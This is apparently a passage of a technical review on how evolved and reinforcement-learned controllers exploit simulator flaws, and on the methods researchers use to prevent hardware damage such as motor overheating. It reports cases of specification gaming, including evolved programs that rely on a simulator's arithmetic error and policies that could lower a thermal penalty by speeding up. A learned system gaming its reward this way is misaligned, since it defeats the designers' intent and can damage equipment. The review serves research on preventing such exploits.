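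Soon every program in the population relied on the error. Feldt found it by tracing one simulated landing, repaired it, reviewed the simulator for similar faults and started again. Feldt then tested each of the 80 programs from the repaired system on 10,000 landings. On average, they met every requirement in 87% of landings, with a range from 64% to 96%.

In *Genetic Programming as an Explorative Tool in Early Software Development Phases*, Feldt (1999) analysed a larger set of 400 programs and looked at each limit separately.

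| Requirement | Limit | Results for the 400 programs |
|---|---|---|
| Stop before the tape runs out | 335 m | Failures with heavy, fast aircraft |
| Force in cable or tape | 360 kN | No violations |
| Deceleration of the pilot | 2.8 g | Most programs had trouble with light, fast aircraft, often by a small margin |
| Force on the hook | Varies with mass and speed | Failures at certain combinations of mass and speed |

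After the arithmetic was corrected, the search stayed within the cable limit every time. Feldt suggested that the cable might be stronger than necessary, but the simulator left out the stretching of the tape and the oscillations it causes, which could produce higher peak forces in a real cable.

The penalty weights may also have mattered. In half of the 80 runs, Feldt doubled the maximum penalty for exceeding the pilot's limit. Averaging his published results gives a failure rate of about 15% in those runs, against 11% in the others. The heavier penalty may have pushed the programs towards other failures, since he found that some programs braked more gently at a greater risk of overrunning. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiment also changed several other settings, and certain combinations of them could have produced the same difference.

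Adding a damage measure to a simulator gives the search something else to exploit. In a 1998 paper, Feldt calls the evaluation environment a single point of failure, because every evolved program depends on it. Treating any undefined or infinite load as the worst possible result would block this exploit. A check on energy would catch a broader class of errors. An arriving aircraft carried up to 88 million joules, which the brakes had to absorb, so a simulated landing in which the aircraft stops but the brakes do no work must be wrong.

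### How far the anecdotes can be trusted

Lehman and colleagues asked researchers on digital-evolution mailing lists for stories and chose 32 anecdotes from 90 submissions. They call the result a "greatest hits" collection. Because they selected the stories for surprise, the collection cannot be used to estimate how often evolved solutions exploit their simulators.

Published papers have the opposite bias, because researchers usually repair the simulator, rerun the experiment and report only the final version. Feldt noted in 2002 that others who worked with evolutionary algorithms had similar experiences but seldom described them in print. The anecdotes come first-hand from the people involved and are good evidence that such exploits happen in many kinds of simulator. They are less reliable on details, as the two versions of the aircraft story show. None of the anecdotes describes a real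 robot that wore out because its simulator had ignored wear.

### Lego structures with joints that fail

When a simulator omits a type of failure, the direct remedy is to add a calculation that predicts it. Funes and Pollack evolved two-dimensional Lego structures in a simulator that computed forces and stresses and predicted whether a structure would fail. The simulator produced plans that a person could follow to build the structures with real bricks.

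Lego makes this fairly easy. The bricks rarely break, but a joint between them separates when the turning force on it is too great, and joints with more studs can resist more force. The simulator has to check whether the joints can share the structure's weight without any of them exceeding its limit. The structure should stand if they can and collapse if they can't.

A horizontal arm of length L and uniform weight w per metre exerts a turning force of wL²/2 at its support, so doubling the length quadruples the load on that joint. In a simulator with unbreakable joints, a search that rewards reach would favour an ever longer and thinner arm. If the joints have a load limit, a longer arm scores better only if the design also strengthens the support or balances the load.

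The evolved designs included a long bridge, a crane and a table, and Funes and Pollack built evolved structures from real bricks. This is good evidence that even a simple model of failure can keep a search to designs the material can bear. However, the problem was much easier than modeling wear in a moving robot, because a Lego joint under a steady load either holds or fails, so the simulator doesn't have to keep a running total of past loads as in Miner's rule.

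### Noise in the unreliable parts

Repairing faults one at a time can take a long time. Lehman and colleagues describe physicists who worked with William Punch to find low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms. The search put all the atoms at the same point in space. The physicists changed their energy model to forbid this, but the next search produced results that broke another physical law. The physicists then ended the collaboration.

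*Evolutionary Robotics and the Radical Envelope-of-Noise Hypothesis* (Jakobi, 1997) proposes a way to use simulators despite their unrepaired faults. It divides a simulator into two parts. The *base set* covers the interactions that the robot needs for its task and that the simulator models reasonably well, such as how the wheels respond to motor commands. The *implementation aspects* are everything else that a controller could come to depend on, including arbitrary values that fill gaps in the model.

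Jakobi's method randomly changes the implementation aspects between trials and scores each controller on its average over several trials. A controller that relies on these arbitrary aspects does well in some trials and badly in others, so it scores lower on average than one that doesn't. The method also varies the base set, but only by about as much as the modelling is likely to be wrong, so the controller has to tolerate small differences between the simulator and the real robot. Domain randomisation is a later, related method.

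The variation has to happen between trials. In earlier experiments by Jakobi, Husbands and Harvey, described in *Noise and The Reality Gap*, the simulator of a small wheeled robot called Khepera sometimes had more noise than the real robot. The noise was meant to prevent exploits, but the extra noise was present in every trial, so controllers could evolve to rely on it. Jakobi later explained that some did, and that they failed badly on the real robot.

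Jakobi tested the full method with a very crude simulator of the Khepera, a robot 5.8 centimetres wide with eight infrared sensors. The robot had to drive down a corridor, detect which side a light shone from, and turn to that side at a junction. The simulator consisted of about 300 lines of code and two look-up tables, with 72 and 80 values. It treated the maze as an endless corridor, which is accurate nearly everywhere because the sensors reach only about 8 centimetres. Near the junction, it varied the sensor readings at random instead of modelling them. In a second experiment, another robot had to tell a triangle from a square with a camera and steer towards the triangle. Jakobi reports that controllers which scored reliably well in simulation behaved very robustly on both real robots.

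Random sensor readings do not discourage rough driving, but the method could still help prevent damage if an engineer treated violent behaviour as something the simulator models badly. For example, after any landing above a certain force, the simulator could randomly weaken a joint, lock it, end the trial or do nothing. Controllers that landed hard would then score unreliably, and the search would favour gentler ones. The engineer would need a rough threshold for dangerous landings but not an exact model of what breaks. Jakobi did not try this, and a threshold set too low would rule out useful movements such as jumps.

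Choosing how much to vary is also hard. Too little variation leaves the exploit in place, and Jakobi warns that with too much, reliable controllers may not evolve at all. Twenty-five years later, Carvalho and Nolfi (2022) observed that researchers still lacked methods for choosing suitable ranges, and they proposed a method for analysing how varied conditions affect the search.

### Trials on real robots

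The *transferability approach*, which Koos, Mouret and Doncieux published in 2013, uses the real robot to find out where the simulator can be trusted. It scores every controller on its fitness in simulation and on an estimate of how closely its behaviour on the real robot would match the simulated behaviour. Testing every controller on hardware would take too long, so the program tests a few and learns to predict the mismatch for the rest from features of how each one moves the robot. The search keeps the controllers with the best compromises between the two scores. On a wheeled robot and a four-legged one, about ten physical experiments were enough to find controllers that worked well and transferred.

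The method works against exploits such as Sims's twitching swimmers. Their real speed would fall far below the simulated speed, so the predicted mismatch would be large and the search would move away from them. But the method would accept a gait that strains the gears while moving the robot as simulated, because the mismatch would be small. It would detect damage only if the damage changed the robot's movement during one of the few physical trials.

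Researchers can also skip the simulator and run every trial on the robot. Jakobi cites an experiment by Floreano and Mondada in which a Khepera robot took 65 hours to evolve the ability to move around without collisions, with each of the 100 generations taking 39 minutes. Resets and breakdowns make any training on hardware difficult, and Jakobi notes that these experiments also need continuous power and automatic scoring.

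Several teams have nevertheless evolved gaits this way. Hornby and colleagues ran the search on board two of Sony's four-legged robots, which measured their own progress with their sensors. One of the resulting gaits went into the first consumer version of the AIBO robot dog. In 2011 Yosinski and colleagues evolved gaits on a physical four-legged robot, and the best were nearly nine times as fast as a hand-designed gait.

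A search on real hardware cannot exploit a simulator's faulty physics, but its results can still depend on the particular equipment and conditions used. Adrian Thompson evolved a circuit on a physical chip to distinguish two electrical signals. It worked perfectly after 5,000 generations, but only at the temperatures in his laboratory, and it relied on manufacturing quirks of that one chip.

Real trials include damage, but it may lower the score of a candidate that didn't cause it. Suppose one gait wins its trial by stamping and weakens a gear in the process. It keeps its high score, while the next gait is tested on the weakened leg and scores lower than it would have on an undamaged one. The search then favours the gait that caused the damage. If the gear breaks during a gentle gait, that gait may score zero because of damage from hundreds of earlier trials.

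Experimenters can reduce this problem by testing gaits in random order and repeating the promising ones. They can also run a reference gait at regular intervals. If its speed falls while the floor and battery charge stay the same, the robot has probably deteriorated.

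## Rapid switching of commands that overheats drone motors

A quadcopter steers by changing the speeds of its four rotors. A learned controller often changes them far more than the flight requires, with commands that can swing up and down hundreds of times a second while the aircraft hardly moves. *Neuroflight* (Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros, 2019) explains how this destroys a motor. Each abrupt command makes the motor's drive circuit change the rotor's speed quickly, which takes a large current. The current heats the windings until the insulation on the wire fails and the bare wires short-circuit.

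The heat produced in a wire is proportional to the square of the current, so a fluctuating current produces more heat than a steady current with the same average. A current that alternates between 0 and 20 amperes averages 10, but it produces twice as much heat as a steady 10 amperes.

### A motor without current or temperature

Neuroflight is flight software in which a neural network replaces the conventional controller of a 432-gram racing drone. The pilot commands rates of rotation. The network receives the error in each rate and the latest change in that error, then sets the power of each motor. Koch and colleagues trained it in a simulator with a very simple motor model. The model multiplies the command by a top speed of 33,422 revolutions per minute and uses a feedback loop to bring the rotor to the resulting speed. It does not include current or temperature, so nothing in the simulator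 can overheat.

Fast switching also hardly lowers a reward based on rotation error, because the aircraft's inertia smooths out its effect. A torque that oscillates 300 times per second disturbs the rate of rotation only a hundredth as much as an equally strong one that oscillates 3 times per second. When the reward depended only on rotation error, the network kept correcting itself without ever settling. The training method explores by drawing actions at random around the network's output and clips any that exceed the motor's range. Koch and colleagues saw that this clipping contributed significantly to the oscillations.

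They then added a reward for small changes in the command whenever the drone was close to the commanded rotation. With the new reward scheme, the changes shrank by 88% in simulation. They also found that penalising the number of oscillations, but not their size, could produce a slow square wave, in which the command jumps less often but by large amounts.

Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) report in *How to Train your Quadrotor* that only one of the dozens of trained controllers from a later version of Neuroflight could fly the real drone acceptably. That controller's commands oscillated most strongly at about 330 cycles per second, and the team had to limit its test flights because the motors overheated. The training reward penalized abrupt changes, but by only 100 points for a jump from zero to full power. Keeping power low near the target earned up to 1,000 points, and two other terms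 had weights of a billion. Mysore and colleagues think these mismatched scales made the terms interfere with each other.

### When on-off control is the best policy

Jumping between extremes, which engineers call bang-bang control, can be the correct solution to the simulated task. Seyde, Gilitschenski and colleagues (2021), in *Is Bang-Bang Control All You Need?*, used a classical result from control theory to work out when. They considered a machine whose motion depends linearly on an action a between −1 and 1. The reward is r(s) − c(a), where r depends only on the state and c is the cost of acting. At each instant the best action is the one that maximises

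q a − c(a)

where q measures how much future reward a slightly larger action would bring. The answer depends on the form of c.

| Cost of acting | Best action |
|---|---|
| None | Full power one way or the other, depending on the sign of q |
| Equal to the size of the action | Zero when q is between −1 and 1, otherwise full power |
| Equal to the square of the action | q/2, up to the limits |

With no penalty, q a is a straight line, so it is highest at one end of the range of a. A squared penalty bends the line into a curve that usually peaks between the limits. The mathematics assumes continuous time, which a simulator's short time steps approximate well. A simulated motor that never heats up or wears out belongs in the first row unless an engineer adds a penalty by hand.

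To test this, Seyde and colleagues trained policies that could choose only the two extremes for each motor. On simulated walking, running and balancing tasks, with four different training algorithms, these policies generally scored about as well as ordinary ones, which could also choose values in between. The ordinary policies mostly came to choose the extremes too.

Penalizing action makes the commands gentler, but it can also stop the policy from learning the task. In versions of the tasks with rare rewards, ordinary policies trained with this penalty learned to save effort and never found the reward, much as the Gran Turismo cars stood still when the penalty for wall contact was too high.

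### A tracking task with a known best action

Learners also settle on switching when it is clearly the worse choice. *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning* (Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues, 2020) introduces a task in which a point on a line has to follow a goal. The policy receives the error s, the distance from the point to the goal, and its action a is added to the point's position. The ideal action is a = s, which reaches the goal in one step.

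The trained agents instead behaved almost like an on-off switch. If a pure switch can only move the point by 1 in either direction, it turns an error of 0.3 into −0.7, then back into 0.3, and repeats this forever. Mysore and colleagues suspect that agents learn to oscillate early in training and that small adjustments cannot correct it.

This task has no motor, no noise and no complicated physics, so a missing heat model cannot have caused the switching. A heat model would only have discouraged it. So on a drone, switching can damage the motors without improving the score, and a fairly small penalty may be enough to prevent it.

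### How CAPS smooths a policy

The remedy that Mysore and colleagues proposed is Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness, or CAPS. It subtracts two terms from J, the quantity that training maximises:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T L_T − λ_S L_S

L_T = ‖π(sₜ) − π(sₜ₊₁)‖

L_S = ‖π(sₜ) − π(s̄ₜ)‖

Here π(s) is the action that the policy chooses in state s, ‖ ‖ denotes the distance between two actions, and each λ sets the strength of its term. The temporal term L_T penalises differences between consecutive actions. The spatial term L_S compares the action in the current state sₜ with the action in a similar state s̄ₜ, which is sₜ plus random noise. A policy with a low L_S changes its action only a little when a sensor reading is slightly off.

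A penalty in the reward affects the policy indirectly, through a learned estimate of future reward that may be inaccurate. The CAPS terms depend only on the network's outputs, so the training program can calculate exactly how to adjust the network to reduce them.

Smoothing the commands with a filter after they leave the network, though seemingly simpler, can degrade control. Mysore and colleagues tried several filters on a well-trained controller in the tracking task. Two caused slight overshoot and oscillation, and a third led to a complete loss of control. A filter delays and alters the machine's response, and the network had been trained on the unfiltered response. Training the network with a filter in place worked on simple tasks but not on the drone.

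To measure the results, the team split each command signal into its frequencies and calculated

Sm = (2 / n fₛ) × Σ Mᵢ fᵢ

where Mᵢ is the amplitude at frequency fᵢ, n is the number of frequencies and fₛ is the sampling rate. A lower score means a smoother signal. A swing of 0.1 at 300 cycles per second adds as much to the score as a swing of 1 at 30 cycles per second.

CAPS improved average smoothness in all 16 combinations of four standard simulated tasks and four training algorithms, with 11 agents per combination. Average reward fell in nine combinations and rose in seven, often by less than the spread between agents. The losses were clearest for balancing a pendulum, where one algorithm's reward fell from −153 to −173 while its smoothness score improved by 87%. The smoother agents took longer to reach the target. For a four-legged walker, rewards rose with all four algorithms.

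### Results on the drone

The team then trained ten CAPS controllers, each from a different random start, and flew them on the Neuroflight drone. For comparison, they also flew a conventional controller and the best Neuroflight network, which they got from its developers. The table gives averages, with the smoothness scores multiplied by 1,000.

| Controller | Tracking error in flight (degrees per second) | Current (amperes) | Smoothness score in simulation | Smoothness score in flight |
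|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 5.01 | 8.07 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| Best Neuroflight network | 5.19 | 22.87 | 3.23 | 4.3 |
| Temporal term only | 7.82 | 7.59 | 0.056 | 1.10 |
| Spatial term only | 14.85 | 4.59 | 0.021 | 0.37 |
| CAPS, both terms | 9.28 | 4.86 | 0.021 | 0.16 |

CAPS improved the smoothness score by 96% and reduced the current by 79%, which the paper reports as an almost 80% reduction in power. At these currents, the drone's 1.5 ampere-hour battery would last about 18 minutes instead of 4. All ten controllers were fit to fly. They followed the pilot's commands less accurately than the Neuroflight network did, but the team considered the error acceptable.

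In simulation, the Neuroflight network's roughness score was already eleven times that of the conventional controller, so the simulator calculated the switching and left out only the resulting motor heating. Even so, smooth commands in simulation don't guarantee smooth commands in flight. The CAPS controllers' commands became about eight times rougher on the real drone, while commands from the controllers with only the temporal term became about twenty times rougher. This difference supports the case for the spatial term, since real sensors are noisy.

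The 80% figure is weaker evidence about CAPS itself than it seems. It compares ten controllers with one that was known to overheat its motors, and Mysore and colleagues do not report how many flights they made. The CAPS controllers also had a much simpler reward, which counted only tracking error and a minimum thrust.

In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore and colleagues achieved nearly the same saving without CAPS. They scored tracking, thrust and smoothness between 0 and 1 and used the geometric mean, the cube root of the three scores' product, as the reward. A smoothness score near zero therefore pulls the whole reward towards zero, whereas in a sum good tracking could make up for jerky commands. The resulting controllers drew 5.86 amperes on average, 74% less than the Neuroflight network, and still tracked accurately, with an error of only 4.20 degrees per second.

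### Power and smoothness as evidence of wear

The CAPS paper concludes that smoother control significantly reduced motor heating and wear. The team measured tracking error, current and smoothness, but not winding temperature or the life of any part. The evidence for less heating is still good, because a motor that draws much less current at similar tasks almost certainly runs cooler, and the team noticed that the motors stayed cooler with the redesigned reward. Since heat destroys the insulation, these motors should also be less likely to burn out.

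The evidence is much less informative about bearings, which can wear out in a motor that never overheats. The smoothness score is also not a reliable substitute for measuring current, because the conventional controller was smoother in flight than the controllers with only the temporal term but drew slightly more current. A direct test would be to replay the recorded commands on identical motors on a bench and count the hours until they fail.

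Newer smoothing methods have not closed this gap. Kwak and Hwang (2026), in *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States*, cite shorter component life as a reason for their method, ASAP. CAPS generates similar states by adding noise, and some of these may never occur in practice. ASAP instead counts states as similar if they could follow from the same previous state. It trains a second output of the network to predict the next action from the previous state, and penalises the policy for departing from that prediction.

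ASAP also borrows a temporal term from an earlier method, which penalises the square of

(aₜ₊₁ − 2aₜ + aₜ₋₁) / (tanh(aₜ₊₁ − aₜ₋₁) + ε)

where a is the command at successive steps and ε is a small constant. If the command rises steadily, the numerator is zero and there is no penalty. If it goes from 0 to 1 and back to 0, the denominator shrinks to ε and the penalty becomes very large. A single jump to a new level costs far less, so the policy can still react quickly.

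With one common training algorithm, ASAP improved smoothness by an average of 43% across six tasks. On a one-legged hopper, the average reward fell from 2,902 to 2,691 with ASAP and to 2,362 with CAPS. Kwak and Hwang ran all their tests in simulation and measured reward and smoothness, but not component life.

### Why a smooth command can still overload a motor

A policy that holds every motor at full power sends perfectly smooth commands. Successive actions are identical, so L_T is zero, and if the policy does the same in all similar states, L_S is also zero. ASAP's penalties are zero too. The smoothness score is zero because its formula multiplies the signal's amplitude by its frequency, and a constant signal has a frequency of zero.

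Yu and Lee (2023), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV*, ran into a version of this problem in simulation. Their agents, trained with the CAPS terms, sometimes produced excessive thrust as they rushed to correct errors. Yu and Lee added a magnitude term,

L_M = ‖π(sₜ) − ā‖

where ā is a normal action. For a policy that commands the four rotors directly, ā is the thrust needed to hover, a quarter of the drone's weight per rotor.

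In *Equivariant Reinforcement Learning Frameworks for Quadrotor Low-Level Control*, Yu and Lee (2025) later used all three terms on a real 2.15-kilogram drone. They gave overheating and mechanical failure as reasons for smoothing, and gave the magnitude term the largest weight. They reported tracking errors, average total thrust and the largest turning force about the vertical axis, but did not measure component life either. Every controller they compared had the same smoothing terms, so the flights do not show how much those terms helped.

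The magnitude term penalizes high thrust but does not account for how long it lasts. A second of hard climbing incurs the same penalty whether the motor is cold or close to its temperature limit.

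## Motor heat that builds up over minutes

A motor can deliver a torque for one second that would overheat it if sustained for half an hour. This matters most for robots that carry weight, because their motors have to produce torque even when the joints are still. *FALCON* (2025) describes a humanoid policy that carried more than 3 kilograms per arm in a MuJoCo simulation that limited each joint's torque but not its temperature. On the real robot, the wrist motors quickly overheated, and the robot struggled with more than 2 kilograms per arm. It could still pull a cart, which takes high torque only in brief bursts.

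*ASAP* (2025), a study of agile humanoid movement unrelated to the smoothing method of that name, reports that motors overheated during data collection and that two Unitree G1 robots suffered some damage. *Berkeley Humanoid* (2024) recommends simulating heat protection during training. *The Open Ant* (2026) describes a small legged research robot whose knee motors repeatedly gave overheating warnings. In a test that stalled the joints under a heavy load, the lighter version of the robot reached its 72 °C cutoff and shut down after about 30 minutes.

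### From torque to temperature

*Joule heating*, the heating of a motor's windings by the current, grows roughly with the square of the torque. If the torque at the humanoid's wrist is proportional to the load, a 3-kilogram load produces about 2.25 times as much heat as a 2-kilogram load.

The simplest thermal model treats a motor as a single lump, or *node*, with one temperature T:

C dT/dt = k τ² − g (T − Tₐ)

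Here C is the heat needed to warm the motor by one degree, τ is the torque, k is the heating power per unit of squared torque, and Tₐ is the temperature of the surroundings. The conductance g is the power that escapes for each degree of difference. MuJoCo's optional motor model has the same form. Under a steady load, the temperature levels off where heating and cooling balance, at the *steady-state temperature*

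T_ss = Tₐ + k τ² / g

The motor gets about 63% of the way there in a time C/g, its thermal time constant.

Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026), in *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, measured k on the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot of about 16 kilograms, by comparing its electrical power with its torques. With its copper at 25 °C, a hip or thigh motor gives off about 12 watts of heat when it produces 5 newton-metres and about 49 watts when it produces 10. At 86 °C, the same torque produces 24% more heat because hot copper has a higher resistance.

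### One hot motor stops the robot

The Go2 shuts down when any one of its twelve leg motors reaches about 86 °C. With the manufacturer's controller and no payload, it lasted about two hours walking at 1 metre per second in a 27 °C room, and its battery still had charge at the end.

The policy that Ségas and colleagues trained without a thermal reward walked in a crouch, which loads the knee motors and heats them. Suppose the thigh and shin both have length L, the foot is directly below the hip, and both segments lean at an angle θ from the vertical. The knee is then L sin θ away from the line of the supporting force F, so its motor must produce a torque of F L sin θ. Straightening the leg so that θ falls from 45 to 30 degrees reduces the torque by 29% and halves the heat.

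The reward in *Controlling the Solo12 Quadruped Robot with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) subtracts the power that the motors lose to Joule heating and friction, summed over all joints. This penalty saves energy, but the robot stops when its hottest motor overheats, and the total loss can rise even as that motor gets cooler.

Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) found in *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W* that the manufacturer's controller overheated the hip motors of the Go2-W, a version of the Go2 with wheels for feet. As the robot rolls straight ahead, its legs gradually splay outwards. The wheels cannot steer, and friction with the ground apparently stops the legs from closing again, so the hip motors work harder and harder. The team trained a policy that lifts each foot about every half second while rolling, which lets the legs return to their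 places.

In a test at about 28 °C, the manufacturer's controller shut down after 34 minutes with a motor at 84 °C. With the new policy, the hottest motor levelled off near 60 °C. The average squared torque at the hips fell from 20.5 to 7.8 N²m², but the total for the four types of joint rose from 40.3 to 46.3, so a penalty on total squared torque would have favoured the manufacturer's controller even though it overheated.

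Motors also differ in how well they cool. Matsuzawa and colleagues suspected that the hip motors run hot partly because they sit inside the body. Measurements by Ségas and colleagues on the ordinary Go2 support this. Each of its hip motors loses only 0.08 watts per degree directly to still air, compared with 0.18 for each thigh or calf motor.

Three invented gaits show that penalising unevenness also has a drawback. The table lists the steady-state temperatures the twelve motors would reach under each gait.

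| Steady-state temperatures | Average | Standard deviation | Result on a Go2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One motor at 90 °C, eleven at 45 °C | 49 °C | 12 °C | Shuts down |
| All motors at 60 °C | 60 °C | 0 | Keeps walking |
| All motors at 90 °C | 90 °C | 0 | Shuts down |

A penalty on the sum or average is lowest for the gait with one motor at 90 °C. A penalty on the variance is the same for the two even gaits, although one of them stops the robot. A policy can also reduce the variance by heating its cool motors. DreamWaQ, the training method that Ségas and colleagues used for their baseline, penalises the variance of mechanical power across joints. Mechanical power is torque times speed, so it is zero even when a motor is straining to hold a joint still.

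### Why an episode hardly registers heat

Ségas and colleagues estimate that a Go2 motor needs 421 joules to warm by one degree. If a change of gait adds 10 watts of heat to one motor, a 20-second episode adds 200 joules, which warms the motor by about 0.5 °C. If the robot keeps walking the same way, the motor ends up roughly 20 °C hotter, so only about 2% of the eventual warming happens during the episode. In the one-node model, these figures imply a time constant of about 14 minutes. The robot's body, which exchanges heat with the motors, warms even more slowly.

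The *credit-assignment problem* is the problem of working out which earlier actions caused a later gain or loss. It is severe for heat because motor temperatures after a good gait and a bad one differ by half a degree at the end of an episode, while random pushes and uneven ground change the score far more. Penalising shutdowns would help even less, because a robot that starts cold cannot get hot enough to shut down within 20 seconds.

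In principle, a learned estimate of future reward could account for the delayed effects of heat. If it captured how much each extra degree reduces future reward, training could penalize each action immediately for the warming it causes, as in the earlier equation for V(s, d). But the estimate is learned from experience, so some episodes must include motors hot enough to affect the score. Matsuzawa and colleagues left temperature out of training, partly because heating takes tens of minutes and is hard to reproduce in an episode. They encouraged foot-lifting through other reward terms, including penalties for uneven torque between the legs and for jerky commands.

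### Limiting how fast a motor may warm

A change in torque immediately changes how fast a motor warms, even though the motor's temperature takes minutes to respond. In *Olaf*, Müller, Knoop and colleagues (2025) applied this fact to a Disney robot of the animated snowman. Its heavy head sits on a slim neck, and the small neck motors are under a costume that traps heat.

Their reward uses a *control barrier function*, which converts a limit on a slow quantity into a limit on its rate of change. Let h = T_max − T be the motor's remaining margin. The limit requires h to stay at or above zero. The barrier condition requires

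dh/dt + γ h ≥ 0

which is the same as

dT/dt ≤ γ (T_max − T)

Here γ is a positive constant, unrelated to the discount factor. The closer a motor is to the limit, the more slowly it may warm, and at the limit it may not warm at all. If a motor starts below the limit and always meets this condition, it never crosses the limit.

Müller and colleagues set T_max at 80 °C and γ at 0.312 per second. A neck motor at 70 °C may then warm by up to 3.1 °C per second, and one at 79 °C by up to 0.3 °C per second. A motor at 85 °C must cool by at least 1.56 °C per second, which is how fast it cools at zero torque in their thermal model. They chose γ to match this rate so that the motor can always meet the condition within the range of temperatures the policy receives.

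During training, the reward falls in proportion to how far a motor violates the condition, so a policy may still violate it if doing so earns enough reward elsewhere. The policy also receives the motor temperatures, so it can behave differently when the motors are hot.

In one test, the robot looked up and slowly turned its head. A policy without the thermal reward heated a neck motor to 100 °C within 40 seconds, and the team stopped the test to protect the motor. With the thermal reward, the robot repeated the motion for an hour, and the motor averaged 77.3 °C in the last minute. As the motor neared its limit, the policy moved the head towards a more horizontal position, which took extra torque at first but less afterwards.

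Motor heating is an easier problem in the neck than in a leg. In the fitted model, the neck motors warm with a time constant of about 26 seconds, so an ordinary episode can include much of the warming.

### Giving a walking policy its motor temperatures

In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) applied the same reward to the legs of a Unitree A1. They added a thermal model to the simulator, with nodes for the twelve motors, the onboard computer and the surroundings. The model updated the temperatures 50 times per second, and the policy received the motor temperatures. The barrier penalty used a limit of 60 °C.

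To make heat matter within 20-second episodes, the team started the motors at random temperatures, up to 10 degrees above the limit. They also varied the payload up to 4 kilograms and added persistent pushes, since an unloaded robot rarely approaches the limit. In simulation, the trained policy held the body higher than the baseline did. In that posture, the legs produced more upward force for the same joint torque, so the motors could support the robot with less torque.

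With this reward, the penalty can depend heavily on the starting temperature because the permitted rate of warming hardly changes within an episode. Ségas and colleagues object more generally that a reward based on the rate of warming mixes up the quality of the gait with the state of the motor. In a one-node model with a time constant of 14 minutes, a safe gait with a steady state of 70 °C initially warms a motor at 30 °C by 2.9 °C per minute. That is faster than a gait with a steady state of 90 °C warms a motor already at 85 °C, which is 0.4 °C per minute. The barrier condition partly corrects for this by allowing cool motors to warm faster.

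The policy also tended to walk cautiously when its motors were cool, which made slopes and stairs harder. A robot that has just been switched on does not need to limit motor heating on a short staircase.

### A second policy that corrects the first

Wan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Balance Motor Thermal Safety and Quadrupedal Locomotion Performance*, tried to remove this caution by dividing the work between two networks. They first trained an ordinary walking policy on slopes, stairs and obstacles, with no thermal reward. They then froze it and trained a *residual policy*, which adds a correction to its output. The target angle of each joint is

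default angle + walking policy's action + residual policy's action

Only the residual policy receives the motor temperatures. Its reward keeps the terms for good walking and adds two penalties. One is proportional to the squared size of the correction, which pushes the correction towards zero when nothing is wrong. The other is each motor's rate of warming, multiplied by a weight that depends on that motor's temperature.

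According to Wan and colleagues, that weight is close to zero for a cool motor and grows exponentially above about 50 °C. A weight of exp(−0.35 (60 − T)) would behave this way, rising from 0.03 at 50 °C to 1 at 60 °C. The published formula instead gives a weight of 1 at every temperature below 60 °C, which looks like a misprint.

The team also trained a single policy that received the temperatures and the same thermal penalty. It ended up standing still on difficult ground, so the team had to retrain it on nearly flat ground to get a usable comparison.

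The simulated robots carried 3-kilogram payloads on stairs and 20-degree slopes, with 300 trials per condition. When the motors started at 30 °C, the residual version crossed about as well as the walking policy alone. When they started at 58 °C, the walking policy overheated in about 70% of trials and the residual version in fewer than 10%.

However, the residual version drifted off its planned path in about 70% of the hot trials on stairs and 45% of those on slopes. Wan and colleagues explain that this version let the robot turn when a motor was heating rapidly, which slowed the heating. Turning protects the motor, but a robot that turns aside on a staircase has not finished its task and might walk off the edge if the staircase is narrow.

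### Penalising the temperature a gait leads to

Ségas and colleagues used a reward that penalises predicted steady-state motor temperatures, which avoids simulating the slow heating itself. If a robot keeps repeating the same gait, these temperatures can be calculated from the average torques and joint speeds, which a simulator can measure within about a second. The policy does not take temperature as an input.

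The prediction needs an accurate thermal model. Theirs has 13 nodes, one for each motor and one for the body. For motor j,

C dTⱼ/dt = Qⱼ − gⱼ(v) (Tⱼ − Tₐ) − Σ gⱼₖ (Tⱼ − Tₖ)

where the sum runs over the neighbouring motors and the body. Qⱼ contains Joule heat, friction in the joint and the idle power of the electronics. The conductance to the air, gⱼ(v), increases with the walking speed v because of the airflow. The body has a similar equation. The strongest link in the network connects the calf and thigh motors of each leg, which sit side by side.

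The team fitted the model to two runs of more than four hours each on one robot. Temperatures alone cannot determine its parameters, because multiplying every heat source, heat capacity and conductance by the same factor leaves the temperature curves unchanged. The team therefore measured the electrical power first. A fit without that measurement gave an idle power of 18 watts for the robot, but the measured value was 44 watts.

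They then checked the model on 21 other runs, which included a second robot and payloads of up to 10 kilograms. The typical error averaged less than 1 °C and was no more than 1.25 °C in the worst run. Leaving out the heat from joint friction made the predictions noticeably worse, so torque alone does not fully explain the heating.

At the steady state every dT/dt is zero, which leaves 13 linear equations with 13 unknown temperatures. In matrix form these are

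A T_ss = b

where A contains the conductances and b the heat sources and the surrounding temperature. (Hot copper's extra resistance adds heat in proportion to temperature, so the equations stay linear.) Solving them takes microseconds, so every simulated robot can do it at every step. The heat capacities drop out, since they affect how fast a motor warms but not where it ends up.

The reward needs a single number from the twelve motor temperatures. The program first rescales each one so that 40 °C becomes 0 and 80 °C becomes 1, and counts anything below 40 °C as 0. With xᵢ as the rescaled temperature of motor i, it then calculates the soft maximum

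( (x₁ᵖ + x₂ᵖ + … + x₁₂ᵖ) / 12 )^(1/p)

When p is 1, this is the ordinary average, and as p grows it approaches the highest value. The team used p = 20. The three invented gaits then score 1.10 for one motor at 90 °C, 0.50 for all at 60 °C and 1.25 for all at 90 °C, so the only gait that keeps the robot walking gets the smallest penalty. A true maximum would also give that gait the smallest penalty, but it would reward cooling only the hottest motor, while the soft maximum also gives some credit for cooling motors that are nearly as hot.

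A policy could also exploit the thermal model. Airflow cools the motors, and in the fitted model a front leg loses about 11% more heat to the air at 1.5 metres per second than at 1. If the model used the robot's measured speed, a policy could lower its predicted temperatures by moving faster than the user asked. Ségas and colleagues instead used the commanded speed, which the policy cannot change. They describe this as a precaution against reward hacking and do not report a case of this exploit.

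They added the penalty only after 5,000 rounds of training, when the policy could already cross the difficult ground. This may have helped keep the robot from standing still, a problem Wan and colleagues saw, although Wan's single policy had also learned to walk before the thermal penalty began.

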